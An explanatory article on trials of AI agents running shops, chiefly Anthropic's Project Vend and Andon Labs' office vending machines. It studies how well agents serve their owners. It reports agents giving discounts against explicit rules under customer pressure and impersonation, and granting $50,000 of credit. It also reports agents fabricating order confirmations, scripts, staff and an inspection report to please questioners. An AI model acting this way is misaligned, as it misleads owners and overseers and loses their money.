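# Field trials of AI agents that run shops and trade on an owner's behalf

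## What it means for an AI agent to run a business for its owner

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, web search and a system for setting prices. Since early 2025, several organisations have put such agents in charge of vending machines, a boutique, a café and a second-hand market. Some of these trials used real goods and money, and others were simulated entirely in software. Most of the real shops come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that builds AI-run businesses to study them. The best known is the small office shop in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which Anthropic's model Claude ran for about a month in spring 2025. Claude was prompted to make a profit and had tools for searching, messaging, taking notes and changing prices.

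The owner is the person or organization whose money is at stake and whose interests the agent is meant to advance. The customers are the people (or, in some trials, other agents) who buy from it. A sale usually benefits both, but the owner wants a higher price and the customer a lower one. Customers can also talk to most of these agents and say whatever they like, which raises the question of whether the agent still serves its owner when they do.

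### How a language model becomes a shopkeeper

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an email or lower a price by itself. To let it act, a developer puts a program around it. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest such program as a loop. The model receives its objective and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a request to use one of its tools, such as the name of the pricing tool followed by a product and its new price. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again. The tools, notes, procedures and prompts around a model are called its scaffolding, and two shops with the same model can behave quite differently because their scaffolding differs.

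Owners tell an agent what they want through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated business, the prompt gives the agent a name (Charles Paxton), an employer, the addresses of a storeroom and a vending machine, and a single measure of success, the bank balance after one year. The owners of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a market for employees' belongings, Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what to sell, what to buy and how to bargain, and the answers became the system prompt for that person's agent.

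Whichever way the owner does it, the instructions have gaps. Nobody can list every customer request in advance, and a prompt about profit does not settle what to do with a customer who wants to pay next month. When the prompt doesn't cover a situation, the agent falls back on habits from its training. Developers train these models largely to help whoever is writing to them, which in a shop is mostly the customer.

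A working day is easiest to follow in a simulation, where the steps come in a fixed order. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent manages 20 vending machines that share a warehouse. Each morning the program books in deliveries, charges rent and sends the agent a short report on cash, recent profit, stock and each machine's sales. The agent then looks up any other information it needs, orders goods that will take three days to arrive, changes prices and sends staff out to the machines. When the agent closes the day, the program calculates what customers bought. In a real office shop, customers write at any hour, several at once, and the agent has to answer them in between placing its orders.

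All this produces a lot of text, and a model can take only a limited amount into account at once, known as its context window. Backlund and Petersson showed their agents the latest 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is a little over 20,000 English words. Older events dropped out of view as new ones arrived. To make up for this, the agents could write to a scratchpad, a store of labelled facts and a database searchable by meaning. The agent in *AutoVend* has a single notebook, which stays intact when the software condenses the older conversation.

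Notes help only if the agent writes down the right thing and later looks it up. In Backlund and Petersson's runs, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote itself a long summary every day and never retrieved one. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines in company offices, describes agents that gave customers false information about special orders, in some cases because the correct facts no longer fitted in the context window. Forgetting also makes loyalty harder to judge, because an agent that has lost track of what an item cost may quote the same loss-making price as one that ignores the cost. Memory does not explain every failure, however. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when the window filled up and when a run went wrong.

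The loop's token use is also a business expense, like rent. The program sends the recent record back to the model at every step, so the owner pays for much of the same text many times. A run of at most 2,000 messages in *Vending-Bench* typically used around 25 million tokens.

An AI agent that runs a shop still needs someone to do the physical work, such as putting cans in the fridge. In *Vending-Bench*, a second program, called a sub-agent, stands in for that person. *AutoVend* charges 35 yuan for each machine that staff visit in a day, however much they do there. In the real offices, Andon Labs' employees restock the machines for a fee. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants at Andon Market who greet customers and fill the shelves while an agent called Luna handles hiring, stock and prices. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office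 launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that these workers have contracts with Andon Labs, not with the agent. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports a similar arrangement at Andon Café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona manages and baristas make and serve the coffee.

Besides doing physical work, Andon Labs' staff in the office trials paid out refunds, reviewed at least some outgoing email and regularly stepped in when a business was going wrong. The profits or losses attributed to the agent therefore partly reflect what these people did.

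### Fidelity, concessions and margin

Economists have long studied what happens when one party (the principal) hires another (the agent) to act for it but cannot watch everything the agent does. The owner of an AI-run shop is such a principal. Fidelity is how well the agent advances the owner's interests while following the owner's instructions. An agent falls short on fidelity if it follows every instruction but gives the stock away, or if it makes money by means the owner has ruled out.

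A concession is anything of value that the agent gives up to a customer: a discount, a gift, a refund or store credit. Margin is the share of the selling price that remains after paying for the item:

margin = (price − cost) / price

In an invented example, an owner has told an agent to sell at a profit and to give no discounts without asking first. A customer wants a steel water bottle. The agent finds one for $24 including delivery, quotes $32 and promises it for Thursday. The margin is $8, or 25% of the price. The customer then falsely claims that a colleague paid a fifth less last week. The agent thanks the customer for mentioning it and cuts the price to $25.60. On Thursday the bottle arrives with a small scratch. The customer points this out, and within a minute the agent apologises and adds $5 of store credit.

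The agent gave this customer excellent service: it was courteous and quick, delivered on the promised date and made no arithmetic errors. The owner took in $25.60, paid $24 for the bottle and still owes the customer $5 in goods, a loss of $3.40 if the credit counts at face value. The owner also pays for tokens and for having the bottle carried to the shelf.

A discount lowers the price but not the cost of the goods, so all of it comes out of the owner's profit. If the margin is a fraction *m* of the price and the discount is a fraction *d*, the discount removes a fraction *d*/*m* of the profit. In this sale the margin was 25%, so a 20% discount took away 0.20/0.25, or 80%, of the profit. On goods with a 10% margin, the same discount would have put the price below cost.

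The agent was plainly unfaithful when it gave the discount, because it broke an instruction by relying on a claim it had not checked. The store credit is harder to judge. Many owners would want to do something for a customer with a scratched bottle, and $5 may be too much without being absurd. If the owner had asked for goodwill at any price during the opening month, both concessions might have been right. So a list of discounts and gifts can't measure fidelity unless we also know what the owner asked for and what the agent knew at the time. Profit is a poor measure too, since a loyal agent can lose money through inexperience or a badly designed shop.

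### Scripted tests, simulations and field trials

The most common way to test a model is with a script that has a fixed task, a fixed counterpart and a known right answer. A simulated customer might ask for a refund after the return period has ended, and the model passes if it follows the policy and refuses. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, and their scores are easy to compare. Shi and colleagues point out that evaluations in commerce typically end when a task, conversation or transaction is completed, but a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards. Fidelity is also hard to test this way, because whoever writes the script has to think of the customer's argument beforehand. The seller of the water bottle would have received full marks on a test that checked price quotations, delivery dates and manners.

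An open-ended simulation sets a fixed span of time instead of a fixed task. Costs accrue even when the agent does nothing, early mistakes carry forward, and the agent is scored on its accumulated economic result. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the aim as reliability over a long horizon rather than single-shot reasoning. Because the simulation is entirely software, researchers can repeat it under the same rules, and Backlund and Petersson ran every model five times.

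The vending simulations are weakest in how they represent customers, which is mostly by formula. In *Vending-Bench*, another model assigns each product a usual price, a usual level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales fall as the price rises. The program then adjusts sales for the weekday, month and weather and adds random noise. *AutoVend* is better grounded, since Shi and colleagues estimated the popularity of products from the records of real machines that had sold 220,128 units. But they chose the price elasticities themselves, between 2.4 and 3.5, and did not validate them. With those values, a product priced 10% above its reference price loses between 20% and 28% of its appeal to shoppers. An agent that prices well in *AutoVend* therefore does so under assumed elasticities, which may not hold at a real machine.

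A formula of this kind responds to prices, but it can't simulate people who plead, bluff or pretend to know the boss. *Vending-Bench 2* partly addresses this by including suppliers who try to overcharge and unhappy customers who demand refunds, though these are still kinds of pressure that the designers foresaw.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) falls between a scripted test and an open-ended simulation. Agents for consumers and agents for businesses converse freely, but software has generated every consumer's wishes and every business's prices. The researchers can therefore calculate the best available purchase, which they couldn't do in a real shop, and compare the agents' choices with it.

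In a field trial, real people deal with the agent over real goods or money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the office shop's second phase, argues that such trials are worthwhile because simulations "only get you so far" and a working shop exposes an agent to situations that nobody had thought to simulate. However, researchers have less control over a field trial than over a simulation. They can't rerun the same events with a different model, the shop's operators change the tools and prompts during the trial, and customers' behavior changes too, for instance when they tire of a joke.

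Who the customers are also matters a good deal. Adversarial customers try to get the agent to act against its owner's interests. In the offices where Andon Labs placed its machines, people usually tried several times a day at each site to fool the agent or talk it out of its rules. Andon Labs accepted that this might sacrifice some realism and valued it as free safety testing. Business Today (2026) reports that customers at the Stockholm café mostly order a coffee without knowing that the manager is an AI. The rate of giveaways in an office full of AI researchers is therefore a bad guide to the rate in a café, and vice versa.

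*Project Deal* had some of the experimental control that field trials lack. Anthropic ran four copies of the same market at once and, in two of them, randomly assigned one of two models to represent each employee. The participants then exchanged their belongings according to the results of one of the four markets. This design makes it much harder to attribute differences between the models to the people or the goods. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs' co-founder Petersson (2026) describes another approach, which turns the operating histories of real cafés and stores into repeatable tests. This should make the tests more realistic, but the records don't show how a customer would respond to a reply the original agent never gave, so the customer has to be simulated from that point on.

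### The trials by date

| Trial | Date | Model or agent | Money | Customers | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vending-Bench* | February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and others | Simulated | Demand formula | Backlund and Petersson |
| Project Vend, phase one | Spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Real | Anthropic employees in San Francisco | Anthropic |
| Seven office vending machines | Up to August 2025 | Six models, among them Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b | Real | Staff of AI and AI-adjacent companies | Andon Labs |
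| Project Vend, phase two | Published December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Real | Anthropic employees in San Francisco, New York and London | Anthropic |
| *Wall Street Journal* newsroom | Published December 2025 | Claude, in the set-ups of both Project Vend phases | Real | Reporters | Anthropic |
| *Magentic Marketplace* | October 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and open models | Simulated | Agents acting for invented consumers | Bansal and colleagues |
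| *Vending-Bench 2* | November 2025 onward | More than 60 models | Simulated | Demand formula, with simulated complaints | Andon Labs |
| Project Deal | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | Real, $100 for each participant | Agents of 69 Anthropic employees, trading with one another | Anthropic |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | April 2026 onward | Luna, a lead agent with sub-agents | Real | Walk-in public | KTVU; Lichtenberg |
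| Andon Café, Stockholm | April 2026 onward | Mona, on Google's Gemini | Real | Walk-in public | Daily Sabah; Business Today |
| Purchasing for a *Fortune* conference | Before June 2026 | Vendo, an Andon Labs agent | Real | About 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters | Lichtenberg |
| *AutoVend* | October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash | Simulated | Demand model based partly on real sales records | Shi and colleagues |

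## Anthropic's office shop in spring 2025

Andon Labs built the first version of Anthropic's office shop in about three days. The company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, recall in Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview from June 2026, that they took the code of *Vending-Bench* and replaced the simulated sales with real ones. They expected the agent to reorder the snacks that sold and try out a few others. They had not designed the shop to take orders, but Anthropic's employees placed them over Slack and soon began haggling.

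### Instructions and tools

The shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the nickname Claudius. A chart of the shop's net worth, which The Decoder reprinted, covers 13 March to 17 April 2025, and TIME puts the starting value at $1,000.

Anthropic published an excerpt from the system prompt. It states that the model owns a vending machine, that its task is to generate profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and that it goes bankrupt if its balance drops below $0. Most of the other lines cover practical details such as addresses, the capacity of the machine (about 10 products per slot) and of the storeroom (about 30 of each product), and the hourly fee that Andon Labs charged for restocking and other physical work. The excerpt contains no rule about discounts, gifts or credit. It also calls the agent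 the owner, although the money was not the agent's own, which makes its loyalty harder to judge.

The agent could research products and suppliers through web search. It also had an email tool for asking Andon Labs for physical help and writing to wholesalers, but the tool could not send real email. Andon Labs played the wholesaler, and nobody told the model. The buying was therefore partly simulated, though the customers and their payments were real. The agent could use a notes tool to store balances and cash-flow projections, talk to customers on Slack, and change the prices on the iPad. Anthropic also told it that it need not stick to snacks and drinks, and customers took full advantage of this.

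Petersson says the founders meant the agent to behave like an entrepreneur. When a customer asked for a product, it was supposed to hold back and perhaps stock the item once five other people had asked for it too. Instead, it did whatever each customer wanted, as an assistant would. The published part of the prompt contains nothing about holding back.

### Discounts and gifts

Employees found that they could get a discount code by asking for one on Slack. Kevin Troy, a member of the Anthropic team that tests its models for risks, told TIME that the agent often gave in when people argued that it was unfair to refuse them a code a colleague had received. Each new code strengthened that argument for the next person. The agent also let many customers lower a price it had already quoted, based on codes it had given to others. Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article *What Is Claude?* adds that employees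 made up codes and that one of them got 100% off.

According to Anthropic, the agent also gave some items away without a discount code, ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 podcast interview, Petersson says one customer got free crisps by pleading that he was very poor and had lost his food stamps. The agent usually rejected such stories, including the familiar one about a kidnapped grandmother. Backlund's impression was that it was good at resisting tricks tried in one or two messages, but always came to accept a story built up over ten or more. Neither founder gave counts, so these are impressions from reading the chats.

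### Cubes, cans and a missed sale

The agent lost the most money on metal. An employee asked, half in jest, for a tungsten cube. Colleagues joined in, and the agent was soon describing a line of "specialty metal items". According to TIME, it ordered around 40 tungsten cubes and sold most of them at a loss. Anthropic explains that the agent quoted prices without doing any research, so it priced some potentially high-margin goods below cost. Employees wanted the cubes as a joke and would probably have paid much more for them.

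The steepest fall on Anthropic's chart comes from the purchase of a large batch of cubes. Buying stock only exchanges cash for goods, so the fall presumably reflects the low prices at which the agent was going to sell the cubes. According to Lewis-Kraus, cube sales on a single day in April reduced the shop's net worth by 17%, or about $150 if the shop was worth about $900 by then. By TIME's figures, the shop lost just over $200 over the whole month and ended at a little under $800. The cubes may therefore account for most of the loss and the discounts on snacks for a smaller part, but this split is a guess because Anthropic reported examples rather than totals.

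The agent was otherwise passive about pricing. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 a can next to a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Replacing the drink with another product would have been more sensible than changing its price. The agent responded to high demand with a price increase only once, when it raised the price of Sumo Citrus, a large mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. For a time, it also asked customers to pay into a nonexistent account on the payment service Venmo.

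Then there was the Irn-Bru. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of this Scottish soft drink, which sells online in the United States for $15. The agent answered that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. The sum is short:

profit forgone = $100 − $15 = $85

The $85 profit would have been a margin of 85%, before delivery and Andon Labs' labour fee. One such sale would have covered about two-fifths of the month's loss. To earn as much from snacks at a profit of $1 each, the agent would have had to sell 85.

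At least some of the agent's failures came from bad shopkeeping rather than an inability to say no to customers. The customer who offered $100 wanted the sale and did not get it, and nobody gained when the agent invented a Venmo account.

### The staff discount

The agent gave Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them asked whether this was wise when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees".

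Take an invented item that costs the shop $2 and sells for $3, so that each sale at full price brings in $1 of profit. The discount lowers the price to $2.25 and the profit to $0.25. Out of 100 sales, 99 now go to staff and one to a visitor:

profit = 99 × $0.25 + 1 × $1.00 = $25.75

Without the discount, the same 100 sales would have earned $100. The discount cuts revenue by about a quarter and profit by about three-quarters. In a more typical shop, where staff are a small minority of customers, the same discount does little harm.

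| Terms | Revenue from 100 sales | Cost of goods | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | $300.00 | $200.00 | $100.00 |
| 25% off for staff, who make 5 of the 100 purchases | $296.25 | $200.00 | $96.25 |
| 25% off for staff, who make 99 of the 100 purchases | $225.75 | $200.00 | $25.75 |

A discount can pay for itself by bringing in more customers, but this shop would have had to sell nearly four times as much to get back to $100. A shrewder shopkeeper might have raised the list price to $4, so that staff paid $3 after the 25% discount and the shop lost nothing.

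The agent began its reply to the employee with "You make an excellent point!" and said that the concentration of customers presented opportunities and challenges. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

It is unclear why the plan lapsed. Anthropic names learning and memory as substantial problems in this phase, so the agent may have forgotten its decision. The employee who argued against discounts persuaded the agent by making a case on Slack, much as others had when they argued for discounts, so it may also never have been firmly committed to the plan. In that case, the next customer to argue for a discount would have been enough to undo the plan, even if the agent had kept perfect notes.

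Anthropic speculates that Claude gave the discounts because its training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to grant requests immediately. It suggests stronger prompts, regular reflection on business results and software for tracking customers. In the longer run, it could imagine training a model on business decisions and rewarding sound ones. The tools were also poor, and the later fixes that Anthropic listed in December 2025 included an inventory system that always showed the agent what it had paid for each item.

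### What the agent did well

The agent was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. It tracked its stock and reordered when supplies ran low. When a customer suggested selling specialized items by pre-order, it adopted the idea and announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. Pre-orders make sense for a small shop because they remove the risk of unsold stock, but they don't prevent it from selling items below cost.

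Anthropic reports that the agent also refused harmful requests from employees, who tried to order sensitive items and to get instructions for making dangerous substances. According to TIME, it would not sell methamphetamine. Lewis-Kraus writes that it declined an inquiry about broadswords and flails on the grounds that medieval weapons are unsuitable for a vending machine.

So the agent could refuse requests from the same people, over the same channel, on the same day that it gave them discounts. The most likely reason is that developers train models extensively to refuse dangerous requests, whereas Anthropic had not trained this one to run a shop. Ordinary assistant training does not teach a model to resist a request for 20% off.

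Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent to run the office vending business. It still thought AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon", because it expected better tools and models to fix many of the failures, and because an AI need only match human performance at a lower cost in some cases to be adopted. The trial covered one model in one shop for one month, which is too little evidence to settle the question.

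### 31 March to 1 April

Near the middle of the trial, the agent began to insist that it was a person. According to Backlund in The Cognitive Revolution, the trouble started when the agent, which wrote in formal business prose, objected to the unprofessional tone of his clipped, Slack-style replies. Lewis-Kraus reports that it complained to Andon Labs' management about an employee's "concerning behavior" and said it had telephoned the main office. Backlund replied that it seemed to have hallucinated the call, since the company had no main office.

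According to Anthropic, on the afternoon of 31 March the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, though no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to look for other restocking services. Overnight it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

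The agent then carried this belief from the dispute with its supplier into its conversations with customers. On the morning of 1 April it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and told one employee that it was already standing at the machine. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a parcel. The agent responded by trying to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

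The episode ended after the agent registered that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security, which never took place, where it supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. The agent gave this explanation to puzzled employees and went back to selling snacks. Petersson says that the episode lasted more than 36 hours and that Andon Labs did nothing to stage it. He says he is no expert, but guesses that the invented meeting notes happened to be the right text to cancel the effect of everything that had come before them.

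Anthropic does not know what caused the episode. It notes that parts of the set-up were deceptive; for instance, the agent was communicating over Slack although its instructions described email. The published prompt calls the agent "a digital agent", so its belief that it was human contradicted its instructions. But the prompt also includes a name and a home office for the agent, from which a model could easily go on to invent a human life.

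Backlund saw the episode as an extreme case of how the agent sometimes invented a story and then looked for a way out of it. It once mentioned a friend from an international snack conference. When employees asked it to invite the friend to speak at the office, it backed away, saying the two had only chatted briefly. That story was harmless to the shop's real owner, but the row with Andon Labs was more serious. The agent was ready to stop working with the only people who could fill its fridge, over tone and a conversation that had never happened.

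### Andon Labs' other machines

According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), the company's seven office machines had made more than $14,000 in sales to more than 500 users by late August 2025, or very roughly $2,000 a machine and $28 a user. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff.

The most expensive incident in the report began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 declared a happy hour, with everything priced at $1, including special orders. A customer, whom the report calls Mark, saw nothing he wanted in stock and asked if he could buy credit for later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer, Ben, then asked to buy 1,000 of those credits for $1,000, saying this would give the business some capital.

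At first the agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless. Ben asked it to do the sum correctly, and it calculated that 1,000 purchases of $50 each came to $50,000 of credit for a payment of $1,000. Moments later it let Ben pay the $1,000 out of the credit he was buying. After $13 of happy-hour orders, he had $48,987 left. Andon Labs puts the direct loss at $49,000.

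The agent multiplied correctly but did not recognize that store credit is a debt and that it had just borrowed on ruinous terms. At a customer's request, it also opened each message with two scores out of ten, one for the customer's trust and one for business. Both stayed at ten throughout the exchange with Ben. Andon Labs thought the agent seemed far more intent on these scores than on profit.

During the same happy hour, a customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck. The agent added the truck to an order that already held a $10 bundle and three tungsten cubes, and gave a new total of $14. It didn't write to Andon Labs for guidance until someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable. It now estimated that the goods would cost $493,345, against $40 of revenue, but it still described Ben's purchase as a major injection of cash. It ended up cancelling the happy-hour orders, so these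 sums reflect only what it was willing to promise.

Andon Labs lists two common mistakes: overly optimistic price estimates, and discounts that agents gave after explicit instructions not to. The discounts matter more for the question of fidelity than the more colourful findings do. One could argue that nobody had forbidden discounts in the Anthropic shop, at least in the published part of the prompt, but these agents broke an explicit rule. The report has no figures for how often they broke it, though, and its examples come from offices where people enjoyed making them do so.

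Andon Labs found that the agent balanced its priorities again when an employee or a well-meaning customer reminded it of its profit goal and asked it to consider whether its plan was feasible. This fits the earlier staff discount episode, in which a sensible objection worked for a few days. Somebody therefore has to keep raising objections, which is much of the work the owner hoped to hand over.

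### False statements to please

Besides giving away money, agents made false claims to keep people happy. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that an agent would readily say an order was on its way before it had contacted the supplier. Once, when staff asked for the order confirmation, the agent wrote itself an email that looked like one and forwarded it to them.

In several of the cases in the safety report, an agent made a false claim and invented details to support it. An agent on GPT-5 said that it used an internal script to fill an Amazon shopping cart. When an Andon Labs employee pressed it, it named the script and listed its inputs. The employee then warned that the company might replace the model or shut the system down, and the agent offered to stop filling carts in advance, without admitting that it had never been able to. An agent on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI,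 invented a pricing team. When Petersson asked for the members' names, the model wrote in its reasoning that it must not fabricate real names, then settled on four fictitious ones. The same model also linked to a safety inspection report that did not exist and summarized its findings.

Andon Labs says that practically all the deception it found was of this type, in which the agent makes something up to satisfy whoever is asking. It grants that deception is hard to tell from hallucination or forgetting. The questioners in these cases were Andon Labs' own people, and in the Amazon case one of them was openly checking how the agent worked. So an owner who relies on an agent's account of its own conduct may get the same pleasing answers as a customer.

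The company found no sign that agents were trying to gain power for its own sake. They sought new customers and markets, as a business would, but did not collect sensitive information or resist maintenance and shutdown. The company was more concerned that the agents' language tended to escalate. In one office, customers were waiting for refunds that Andon Labs paid by hand, and the staff did not respond for some time. The managing agent's reasoning filled with warnings in capital letters about a "nuclear payment" apocalypse, and it created many useless notes and tasks. In extreme cases, according to the report, agents in this state stopped using their tools efficiently.

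Other failures did not involve pleasing a customer. Petersson recalls an agent that tried to buy five items at about $500 each and got an error because it had only around $1,600. It then bought three, which left it with roughly $100.

People caught the most serious problems before any money was spent. At one office, the Slack connection showed agents only a user's name, so pranksters copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded the agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person still had to complete every purchase. Human reviewers also stopped an agent from emailing MIT about licensing its algorithms on behalf of a customer who pretended to have $1 million. Andon Labs said it would keep a person involved in high-stakes actions until it was certain that the models and its own controls could withstand such attempts.

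## The same shop with better tools and an AI manager

Andon Labs had found that its agents ran a shop more sensibly when someone reminded them about profit. In phase two of Project Vend, Andon Labs and Anthropic gave that job to a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, and made it the shopkeeper's manager. They also gave the shopkeeper newer models and better tools. The shop went from losing money to making it, but Anthropic, which published the results in December 2025, attributes little of the improvement to the manager.

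### New models, tools and colleagues

The shopkeeper, still nicknamed Claudius, ran first on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained neither model for shopkeeping and added no new software to block manipulation. But it revised the instructions and made the following additions.

| Addition | What it did | Phase one |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records | Kept track of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | The agent relied on its own notes |
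| Purchase costs in the inventory system | Always showed what the shop had paid for an item | The agent sold some goods below cost |
| Web browser | Let the agent check prices and delivery terms on sellers' sites | The agent had only a web search |
| Payment links | Let the agent collect money before ordering goods | The agent risked buying goods that nobody then paid for |
| Required checks | Made the agent research cost and delivery time before quoting | The agent quoted low prices and early dates off the cuff |
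| Clothius, a merchandise agent | Designed and ordered custom goods | One agent sold everything |
| Seymour Cash, a manager agent | Set targets and ruled on requests for leniency | No manager had to approve a concession |

Claudius could also set itself reminders and send out feedback forms. It still could not make payments, so it had to go to a person before every purchase.

Backlund told Latent Space that phase two also ran several copies of Claudius in parallel, because a single agent with ten Slack threads open had to jump between unrelated orders as messages arrived, and customers got poor service. Each copy had the context for its own thread and shared some memory with the others, so that customers still seemed to be talking to one shopkeeper.

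Phase two is a before-and-after comparison with no control group. Anthropic says the phases were not clearly separated because it changed the system throughout. It also says employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which would have reduced the discounts even if the agent had not changed. Over the same months, the shop added a second machine in San Francisco and new sites in New York and London. Anthropic could have run one of these sites without the AI manager for a while and compared the results, but it reports no such test. The figures therefore show that the shop improved, but explanations of why it improved rest largely on the judgment of the people who ran it.

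### Weekly profits

Anthropic's chart of weekly profits from March to December 2025 shows heavy losses in April and May and a profit every week from October onward, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic makes the slightly weaker claim that weeks with a negative margin were "largely eliminated" as the phase went on.

The chart combines all the locations. Anthropic marks when each new machine opened but doesn't report results for each one, so profits in San Francisco could be offsetting losses in London, or the reverse. Any new site that makes money also raises total profit, so a better week in November need not reflect better management. The change from loss to profit is more informative, because if the new machines had been run the way the shop was in phase one, they would have made the losses larger.

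Anthropic does not say whether it deducted the cost of tokens or human labour. In a shop that sold a few hundred dollars' worth of goods on a good day, either cost could turn a small profit into a loss. In a joke about the shop's expansion abroad, Anthropic also says that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

Some of the best results came from merchandise. Employees asked for it so often that Andon Labs built Clothius, an agent with tools for placing images on objects and ordering the finished goods. Clothius mostly made T-shirts and hats, but its most popular custom product was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding. The stress balls had a margin above 40%, according to The Decoder's reading of Anthropic's product chart, while hats with the shop's own brand name, Vendings and Stuff, sold at a loss of about 50%. If that loss is measured against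 the sale price, as margins usually are, a hat that cost $15 sold for $10. Anthropic is not entirely sure why the hats were so cheap.

Clothius even made money on some types of tungsten cube, the product that had hurt the shop's finances most in phase one. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself. Anthropic does not say whether the profits account for the price of that machine.

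Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because the two agents had clearly separate roles, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink. The goods may also have helped, since nobody could get a branded stress ball for less elsewhere. Claudius, by contrast, had once tried to sell Coke Zero beside a fridge that held it for free.

### Seymour Cash

Because Claudius kept behaving like an obliging assistant, Andon Labs set up a second agent to supervise it. Petersson told Latent Space that they prompted the second agent "super hard to be super capitalistic". Claudius organised a staff vote on the new agent's name and for a time said that an employee had won the agent's job.

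The manager had a tool for setting objectives, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel the two agents shared, where they also discussed strategy.

One of the manager's messages, which Anthropic quotes, praised Claudius for a day's revenue of $408.75, or 208% of target. It then compared revenue for the third quarter with a target of $15,000. The shop had taken $2,649.20, which the manager correctly gave as 17.7%, and it put the remaining gap at $12,287.25. The subtraction is wrong:

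$15,000.00 − $2,649.20 = $12,350.80

The stated gap is $63.55 too small. An out-of-date figure would not easily explain this, because revenue normally accumulates, so an old gap would be too large. The error is only about half a percent of the gap and probably did no harm. Still, Andon Labs had created this agent to keep track of the money, and a spreadsheet would have done the subtraction correctly.

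The target was ambitious, roughly equal to what all seven of Andon Labs' office machines had sold in total by late August 2025. It was also a revenue target, and an agent can raise revenue by selling items below cost. To prevent this, the same message set a minimum margin of 50%, so every item had to sell for at least twice what it cost. The margin on the hats was clearly lower, so either Clothius sold them when the rule was not in force or the manager did not enforce it.

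The message also required the manager's approval for all financial decisions. Claudius asked for it, and the manager refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many.

Some of the approvals may have been right, since a shop should refund a customer whose order never arrives. Needing approval may also have led Claudius to turn down some customers without asking the manager, and those refusals would not appear in the count. So the ratio shows that the manager was lenient, but not how much money this cost.

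### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After the shop got an AI manager, it gave about 80% fewer discounts and half as many free items, but three times as many refunds and twice as many store credits. Anthropic points out that a discount leaves the shop with part of the price, while a refund or credit gives up all of it.

Let *D*, *G*, *R* and *C* be what discounts, gifts, refunds and credits cost the shop before the manager arrived, over some fixed period. If the average cost of each kind of concession stayed the same, then:

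cost before = *D* + *G* + *R* + *C*

cost after = 0.2*D* + 0.5*G* + 3*R* + 2*C*

The second total is smaller than the first only if

0.8*D* + 0.5*G* > 2*R* + *C*

The left side is what the shop saved on discounts and gifts, and the right side is the extra it spent on refunds and credits. Leaving gifts and credits aside, the shop came out ahead only if discounts had cost at least two and a half times as much as refunds. Two invented shops show how the same percentages can lead to opposite results.

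| Weekly cost | Shop A, before | Shop A, after | Shop B, before | Shop B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | $100 | $20 | $100 | $20 |
| Gifts | $100 | $50 | $40 | $20 |
| Refunds | $20 | $60 | $50 | $150 |
| Store credits | $20 | $40 | $30 | $60 |
| Total | $240 | $170 | $220 | $250 |

Anthropic published none of the four costs, so nobody outside the project can tell which of these shops its own resembled.

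The assumption about average costs may also be wrong. A 20% discount on a $10 item costs the shop $2, but a full refund costs $10, so one extra refund cancels the savings from five avoided discounts. A refund on an expensive special order cancels the savings from many more.

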